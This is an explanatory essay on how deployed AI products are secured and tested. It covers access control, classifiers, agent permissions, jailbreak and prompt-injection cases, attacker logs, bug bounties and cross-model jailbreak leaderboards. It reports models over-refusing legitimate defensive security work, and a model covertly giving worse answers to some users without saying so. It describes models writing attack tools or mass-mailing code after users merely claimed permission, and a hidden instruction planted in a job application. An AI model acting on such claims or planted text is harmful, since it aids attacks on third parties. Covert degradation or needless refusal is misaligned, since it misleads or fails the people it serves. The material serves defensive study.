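# The security boundaries of deployed AI products: why they are constantly tested, and whether they keep pace with AI capability

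## What are the security boundaries of an AI product?

An AI product is a trained model together with everything a company builds around it so that people can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives the example of a chatbot, which combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. Commercial products usually add accounts, spending limits, permissions, network rules and contracts. Much of this exists to limit who can use the model and what it can do. A security boundary is a point where the product controls who or what may pass, such as a login page, a filter on incoming questions, or a network rule that keeps a program off the internet.

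Ordinary computer security uses the term "security boundary" more strictly. Microsoft, in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (updated May 2026), reserves it for separations between code and data "with different levels of trust", such as between two users of one computer, and says that it intends to fix serious flaws in them. It lists separately, as "defence in depth", features that make an attack harder but have limits by design, and by default it issues no fix when someone gets around one. By that test, the account check on an AI product is a boundary, while a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack is closer to defence in depth. The looser sense suits AI products better, because they rely so heavily on filters and refusals.

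### One request, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks her company's AI assistant to find the invoice that a supplier emailed this morning, check the arithmetic, and put the payment date in her calendar. One company developed the model, a cloud provider hosts it, and a software firm built the assistant. Products differ in the number and order of their checks, but a request like this typically passes through six stages.

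It starts with the account and payment check. Software compares the manager's password with a stored record, then looks up whether her employer's plan includes this model and has credit left. This is access control, which consists of a rule about who may use a model or what a user or program may reach, and the mechanism that enforces it. One definition in the *access control* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the phrase "pre-established policies and rules", meaning that the rule exists before the request arrives. But the rule can use only facts in the record. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

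The next boundary is the input classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It should let an ordinary request, such as a question about an invoice, through. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. A block doesn't have to end the conversation. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. More than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

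The model then receives the manager's words, along with standing instructions from the firm that built the assistant. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. That text may be an answer, a refusal, or a call for a tool. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Classifiers and misuse monitoring are also safeguards.

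Here the model requests an email search, which makes the assistant an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to take actions such as running code, browsing or sending email. The model only writes out the name of a tool and what to look for. Ordinary software then carries out the search with whatever permissions the company has granted. A careful company would let the assistant read this mailbox and add calendar entries, but not send mail or make payments. This follows the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs, or "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" in the wording of NIST's *least privilege* entry. If checking the arithmetic takes some code, the software can run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, for example by having no internet connection. The software then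 returns the invoice text to the model, so a single prompt contains both the manager's words and the supplier's.

As a second check, an output classifier screens the draft answer before the manager sees it, because a request that looks harmless can still produce a harmful answer.

Last, the product logs the request, the answer and the tool calls. These logs let staff find what a check on one message misses, such as an attack spread over many small questions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He argues that an attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early.

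Logs are also a point of dispute because they hold customers' confidential business information. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models. Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, and the company responded with a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic says this can match the privacy of keeping no data while still letting the company police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

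### The five boundaries and who runs them

The manager's request involves only some of a product's limits. All the limits together form five boundaries: who may use the model, what the model will help with, what an agent may access, the computers and suppliers around the model, and the stored weights.

Accounts, payment and, for a few models, vetting determine who may use the model. This boundary keeps out people with no right to the service, including users the developer has banned. The developer manages it for customers who buy directly. When a business buys access for its staff, the business issues and withdraws individual logins, often with sign-in tools from its cloud provider. This check is sometimes very important. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users.

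The limits on what the model will help with protect people outside the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone might plan with it. The developer trains the refusals and usually runs the main classifiers, and the firm that builds an application can add its own filters. These limits are hard to set because the same help can serve both good and harmful purposes, a problem known as dual use. For example, a search for flaws in a program can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose development required scientists to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

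Permissions determine which mailboxes, files, websites and payment systems an agent's tools can access. This boundary protects the data and money of the user and of anyone else whose systems the agent could reach. Application developers build these controls and business customers configure them, so a customer who grants every permission can undo a developer's precautions.

An AI product relies on servers, networks, code libraries and contractors as well as the model. An intruder who breaches one of these may read logs or customers' data without sending the model a prompt. The cloud provider secures its machines and keeps customers' processes separate from one another. The developer, the business customer and each supplier are responsible for their own systems, and contracts define each party's obligations to the others.

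The stored weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on a private server without the developer's account checks or external classifiers, and without logs the developer can read. The developer and any cloud company that stores the weights guard them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which removes this boundary. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from such open-weight models, and that developers cannot patch copies they no longer host.

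The provider and the customer share the work of securing an AI product, and the customer's share grows with how much it builds itself. In its guidance on shared responsibility for AI, Microsoft distinguishes between customers who buy a finished assistant, those who build their own application on a model service, and those who rent machines and run everything themselves.

One incident can involve nearly all of these parties. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), works through a case in which an attacker gets a customer-service chatbot to expose personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that should contain the damage. The application developer is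 responsible for the input checks and data controls that should have kept the chatbot away from those records. The business that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could access and for planning for incidents. CoSAI proposes making exactly one party accountable for each component, and says that firms today usually blame each other.

### Fixed rules and learned judgements

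A login check applies a fixed rule based on whether the password matches the record, so politeness, urgency or clever phrasing will not change the result.

A refusal, by contrast, comes from training. The developer shows the model many examples of requests it should decline, and the training adjusts the weights so that the model is likely to refuse similar requests. The model then relies on a learned judgement about language, not a list of forbidden questions. That judgement can vary with wording, so two people who want the same thing may get different answers if they phrase it differently. AISI saw this unevenness in its tests even within one category of misuse, where models answered some malicious requests without any trick.

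Classifiers are learned too, even when they are based on written rules. Anthropic writes rules for what its biology classifier should block and allow, produces training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on the examples. The trained classifier only approximates the rules, so it blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones. To reduce the misses, a developer can add a safety margin by having the classifier deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. As a result, a programmer's request for help with an ordinary bug may be blocked.

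Fixed rules also fail, as when someone logs in with a stolen password or an administrator grants the wrong permission. The main difference is that a flaw in a fixed rule can be fully repaired. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Engineers learned to prevent it by writing queries so that the database can never read the form's contents as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models, which treat everything in a prompt as text to continue. He thinks the risk can be reduced but not eliminated, and he advises designers to rely on fixed limits on what the system can do.

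That advice is easier to follow for some boundaries than for others. A company can list the mailboxes an assistant may open, but it can't list in advance every way someone might ask for help with a crime, so the boundary on what the model will help with has to depend largely on learned judgement. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to users who try to get around its safeguards.

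### Three failures that look alike

In each of the following cases, someone gets something from an AI system that they should not have, but the attacker, the broken boundary and the remedy differ.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. The person doing it may be an authorised user with a valid account. CoSAI describes a similar but milder commercial case, in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Many jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. For example, a single form of words might unlock every kind of hacking help that a model should withhold.

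Each tester sets its own threshold for that label, so two testers could disagree about whether the same prompt qualifies. Anthropic applies it to a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. AISI calls a universal jailbreak strong only if the answers are also nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Much of the public evidence comes from red-teaming, which is authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. AISI's staff, for instance, pose as attackers by arrangement with the companies whose models they test.

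Prompt injection can happen without a dishonest user. Somebody plants text in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads the text incorrectly processes it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one application contains a hidden line instructing the system to approve the candidate. The recruiter has done nothing wrong, and the candidate has no account on the system. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the supplier's invoice in the office manager's mailbox contained a hidden instruction to forward all her other invoices, an assistant without permission to send mail could not carry it out.

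The remaining failure is unauthorised access, where someone reaches a model they were not allowed to use. A thief might use a contractor's stolen password to sign in to a model that its developer reserves for vetted security teams. He doesn't need unusual prompts, and the model and its classifiers may work exactly as the developer intended. Cancelling the password shuts him out, which retraining a classifier would not do. It would not have helped against the hidden line in the job application, however.

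## Who tests these boundaries, and why does the testing never stop?

Seven groups test the limits of AI products: curious users, professionals whose legitimate work a model has refused, hobbyists who want a reputation, paid researchers, criminals, states, and companies that want to copy a model. The groups overlap, and a log of failed requests often won't show which group a person belongs to.

Many people test these boundaries for fun. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an early study of people who attack language models, participants named curiosity, fun and concern as motives. Some treated it as a game, and one challenged friends and family to play. Others enjoyed the attention. One participant recalled that about 100,000 people saw a tweet of ChatGPT's rewrite of "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. That request broke no safeguard, but a screenshot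 of a model doing something it should refuse can attract a similar audience.

A professional may test these boundaries without meaning to. If a model refuses to explain some malware to a security analyst, the analyst will probably rephrase the question and try again, as an attacker would.

Paid researchers look for weaknesses with permission. Those interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had come to the work through competitions, their employers, or gaps they saw in existing methods. One wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act. Prizes attract others. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who can break leading companies' models, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

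Criminals want help with fraud, extortion and break-ins. Many also want stolen logins to resell or use for their own work. States want intelligence and military advantage, and rival developers want answers they can use to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

### What attackers' own logs show

Some of the most direct evidence about attackers comes from their mistakes. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a record of prompts on the user's machine, and hackers had accidentally exposed some of these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected them and published an analysis in August 2026. Its analysts read the prompts together with the code, configuration files and stolen data found with them, and sorted the activity into writing malicious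 software, expanding criminal operations, and hunting for software flaws.

They found no sophisticated tricks for getting past safeguards. Usually the user told the model "I'm allowed to do this", and it complied. One user with little programming skill claimed to be testing the defences of a home network and got a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model later began to refuse, probably because so many machines were connecting to the tool, but by then it had written the basic version and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. In another case, a model objected that a mass-mailing plan was close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user claimed the addresses belonged to his former members.

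Models sometimes refused. When one user asked for a test of a company's systems, the model replied that this would be illegal without permission and asked for a bug-bounty page or a written agreement. But the same operator could get different responses in different conversations. In a set of 64 sessions, a model sometimes required written authorisation before attacking a live website and at other times accepted "it's my own site". Another user switched from a model that kept refusing to an "uncensored" one, which did the work.

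Talos doesn't say how many logs there were, so we can't tell how many cases its "most of the time" covers. The sample also leans towards people careless enough to expose their files, and some of them may have had the permission they claimed. Talos judged one person hunting for flaws, who had gathered more than 40 findings under a real private bounty programme, to be a legitimate researcher. The logs are good evidence that a claim of permission alone can work on several companies' models, but we can't calculate a success rate from them.

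### What a developer sees

A developer can see which accounts send the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic attributes them to suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and political activists, and says that the more sophisticated ones "continuously test our safeguards".

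The cases involve several different boundaries. One Russian-speaking operator, whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with state espionage, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. His AI agents tested his malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products couldn't detect it. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a model. A criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days but failed to reach his target, an unreleased Claude model.

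The only reported misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos models, was a case of copying by a rival. Stronger safeguards may explain why there was only one case, but Fable 5 had also been on sale for less than three months when the period ended. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it can report only what it detected.

Talos and Anthropic differ on how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic says AI has closed much of the gap between state teams and lone operators. In an earlier study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, roughly how well someone coordinates AI tools into one operation, separated high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill did. Talos found that novices could get working malicious tools but couldn't improve them, while experts built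 far more capable systems. Part of the disagreement may come from selection, since a novice who got nowhere would not appear among Anthropic's notable cases.

### Why failure is cheap

Testing continues partly because a failed attempt costs little. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers accept repeated failure because each attempt costs so little that a few successes are enough for a profit. The paper is about attacks on software, but the reasoning also applies to attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A program can send the prompts, and a thief using someone else's API key doesn't pay for them.

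Jailbreaks are also easy to share. One person may spend months finding a jailbreak that others can copy in a minute. Testing starts over with each new model, because a technique that failed on the old weights and classifiers may work on the new ones, and one that worked may fail. When OpenAI moved its bounty for biology jailbreaks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, researchers had to start looking again.

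A simple calculation shows what cheap attempts can do. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. Each attempt then has a 0.999 chance of failing. The chance that 1,000 in a row all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. For a chance *p* per attempt and *n* attempts, the formula is:

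1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in 3,000. If the defender cuts the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000, the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. The attacker can raise it back to 63% by making 10,000 attempts.

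### Where the calculation breaks down

Some requests are much easier than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally hard. As an extreme example, suppose that one request in 100 has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other 99 have none. The average is still 0.1%, yet 1,000 attempts at each request would succeed on only one of the 100. Attackers will therefore usually fail if they need one particular answer, but will soon succeed if any harmful answer will do.

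In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the single chance of success with a beta distribution of chances across requests. Under their model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *n* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^−α, where α depends on how many requests are very unlikely to succeed. If α were 0.5, ten times as many attempts would cut that share to about a third, a much slower decline than the simple formula implies. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

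VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, without safeguards, a prompt injection against a Claude Opus 4.6 agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% by the 25th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times. That is encouraging, but a safeguard that failed 0.1% of the time would also have about an 82% chance of stopping 200 independent attempts.

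Reported success rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on open-weight models that collected 100 answers to each unchanged request. A simple keyword check scored the attack as 100% successful, but the rate fell to 50% when another model graded the answers. Even at the lower rate, one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request on later attempts.

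Attackers learn from earlier attempts, which raises their chances of success. Anthropic describes a rival lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. Once an attacker has a reliable technique, the chance of success on the next attempt may rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% until the developer responds.

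Detection lowers the attacker's chances because a thousand failed attempts from one account make a conspicuous pattern. David C's advice on logging failed tool calls rests on this assumption. Suppose the developer closes each account after 50 attempts. In the original example, each account would then give the attacker about a 5% chance of success, and reaching 63% would take 20 accounts, so the price of an account would matter more than the price of a prompt.

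Banned accounts can be easy to replace. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Stolen keys cause a similar problem because the thief's requests mix with those of the key's owner. Running an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't require an account that could be closed.

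Strong safeguards can still lead attackers to switch to other models. Staff at one Chinese lab gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Fable 5's safeguards worked, but the problem moved to other models.

### How bounties and disclosure use the testing

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. It often goes with responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and allows time for a repair before publishing. Software companies have long used both. OpenAI's bounty program rewarded reports of 409 conventional security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI has since raised the program's top payment, for exceptional critical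 findings, to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

AI misuse doesn't fit well into bug bounty programmes because a model can give harmful help even when its software has no conventional flaw. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for these cases, including reliable prompt injection.

Bounties for universal jailbreaks are more restricted. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a researcher applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement, and gets free access to a test version with the same model and classifiers as the company's most advanced public product. Anthropic supplies a set of harmful biology questions and pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that works across them, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It also uses the attempts to test its monitoring. OpenAI (2026) runs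 a similar private programme for biology, and in July doubled its reward to $50,000.

The company must then decide which reports are serious. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and proposed a five-level severity scale. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest level regardless of the other factors. Anthropic had made a similar argument soon after Fable 5's launch. It said of a researcher's public claim that the model's answers contained only general information from public sources, Eduard Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek.

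Secrecy is the main drawback of the private programmes. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not publish even a repaired jailbreak without permission, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the company responds. But the case for secrecy is reasonable. When someone publishes a flaw in a web server, the server's administrators can protect themselves, but customers can't retrain an AI developer's classifier. Publishing a working jailbreak therefore helps attackers more than customers, unless the developer has been ignoring the problem and needs public pressure to fix it.

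Bounties don't reliably turn attackers into allies either. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. AI has also made bounty programs harder to run, because novices can now have a model write and submit reports they couldn't explain themselves. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

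### When filters stop the defenders

Security professionals complain that strict safeguards obstruct the people who would find and fix flaws. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker can use them. These figures count vague or generic answers as refusals.

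The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak.

This seems to contradict Talos, which found that claims of permission usually worked. But the competition study tested three models from 2024 with single questions, while many of Talos's cases involved long sessions with coding assistants. The model could not check the claim in either setting, so making it more trusting would help criminals as well as honest students.

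A model's refusal can cause serious problems during a real attack. When intruders breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos.

Anthropic accepts part of the complaint. It intends Fable 5's classifiers to allow log analysis, incident response and the study of malware, although their safety margin blocks some of this work. It deliberately blocks bug-bounty work and penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. Both require the same steps as a real intrusion but differ in who is asking and with what authority. Anthropic expects to keep the block until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors".

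## How well do the safeguards on public models hold?

Claude Fable 5 has several safeguards, including the blocks on bug-bounty work and penetration testing, and an attacker must get past all of them. Anthropic says none is a perfect defence alone. The company had reason to be careful because, by its account, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before the June 2026 launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

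### The layers around Fable 5

Besides its refusal training, Fable 5 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests and jailbreak attempts. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A biologist whose harmless question triggers a classifier therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. Because false alarms do less harm, the company can flag more requests than it otherwise could.

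Users object more to the fallback when they aren't told about it. At launch, Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier AI models. Critics said this made the model hard to benchmark and trust. Anthropic soon began openly switching these requests to Opus 4.8 instead, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported.

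The last layer is monitoring of stored traffic. Anthropic uses this data to look for attacks and to find false alarms. It says it won't train models on the data, logs all human access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

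Adding layers of safeguards helps less when the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three make the same mistakes, 10% still get through. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, because wording that misleads the model may also mislead a classifier trained on similar text.

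### Where the cyber classifier draws the line

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes and has published examples of each:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until there are better controls on who is asking |
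| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, log analysis, security training | Allow; most blocks are false alarms |

Defenders sometimes do things on the prohibited list, such as testing whether their own security software can be evaded. Anthropic blocks these uses anyway because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, game cheating or web scraping, although separate classifiers cover some of them.

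The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding depends on what other models can do. Anthropic would like Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find, but the classifier should block requests to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find. The same request can move from high-risk to low-risk as competing models improve. The classifier's task is also difficult because it may have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

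Most blocks of low-risk requests come from the safety margin. A classifier typically scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that threshold widens the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also limits what some jailbreaks can unlock. Wording that makes a request look slightly safer than it is might get a borderline harmful request through if there were no margin. With a wide margin, it may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and at the end of June it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that category.

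Anthropic has since loosened its biology safeguards and tightened its cybersecurity ones. At launch, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. It later changed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, while keeping a safety margin. It also retrained a cybersecurity classifier after one reported bypass, and that classifier now flags more harmless coding and debugging than before.

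### Why an accurate classifier blocks so many harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the requests it blocks will be harmless. For example, if a service receives 10 million requests and 100 are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

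The classifier catches 99 harmful requests and misses one. It also blocks 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 100,000, so only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful.

Now suppose the developer widens the safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. The expected number of misses falls from 1 to 0.1, while the number of harmless requests blocked rises to about 300,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could cause. It might be worthwhile for help with a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for help with a crude phishing email. A better classifier would avoid some of this trade-off. If it still caught 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless ones, the number of harmless requests blocked would fall to about 10,000.

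In the example, about 999 of every 1,000 blocked requests are innocent, so a developer shouldn't ban someone for a single block. Staff need other evidence, such as a pattern across many requests from the same account, which is one argument for keeping the traffic.

If one person sends 100 rephrasings of the same harmful question, a single miss may give them all they need, whereas 100 people with different aims would get only one answer among them. A 99% catch rate on ordinary harmful requests is also weak evidence of how well the classifier catches requests deliberately reworded to get past it.

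Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a fallback. This figure doesn't measure how often Fable 5's classifiers are wrong, because it counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct blocks.

### What the tests before launch found

Anthropic and its partners tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. In the simplest test, where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

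Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to complete a short offensive task. Fable 5 resisted it better than the company's earlier public models. But most of these tasks were simple, and some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system.

AISI got further than the bounty hunters, making progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing window. This is a reason to be cautious about the 1,000-hour figure, since a specialist team may achieve in one hour what would take less experienced people many.

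OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released in July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company says the cyber safeguards on the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Some of the new classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an answer partway through. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepted more false alarms, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

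### One test for four companies

Results like these are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, applied the same test to flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

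The researchers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of which they adapted from published research, public code and online communities. These can form more than 100 million variants. The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, choosing building blocks that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to a particular model.

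They tried the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for specific technical help, and two outside experts checked each of these. The other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the variants in three stages. A variant first had to work on at least half of a sample of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on over 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

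| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random variants worked, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Timm and colleagues found that the expert-guided variants succeeded in the same domains where random search had done well, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

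For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate that an attacker using their method would need to spend at least $14,200 per domain to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The automated graders probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. People checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The undercount probably doesn't explain the zero success rates, because the hand-checked sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, and after a second review people found no real jailbreak among them.

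### What the filters covered

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two that failed elsewhere. A baseline test, which sent the same requests without a jailbreak, suggests why. Gemini's provider rejected at least 97% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, and Grok's rejected more than 80%. Neither provider rejected any of the cyber requests at that stage. The models themselves nearly always refused those requests when there was no jailbreak, but there was less to stop an attacker who got past the refusal training.

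Fable 5's filters rejected every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters rejected fewer than 3% of the chemical requests in advance, yet the test found no universal jailbreak there either. A model can therefore do well without strong filtering of incoming requests, and OpenAI's checks during generation may partly explain Sol's result.

Newer models weren't always safer. Expert-guided variants included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains and had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search.

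FAR.AI also used the test to define a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds covered can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI deliberately set the standard low enough that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that other companies already use. A model that fails therefore has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented, though a model that passes may still be insecure.

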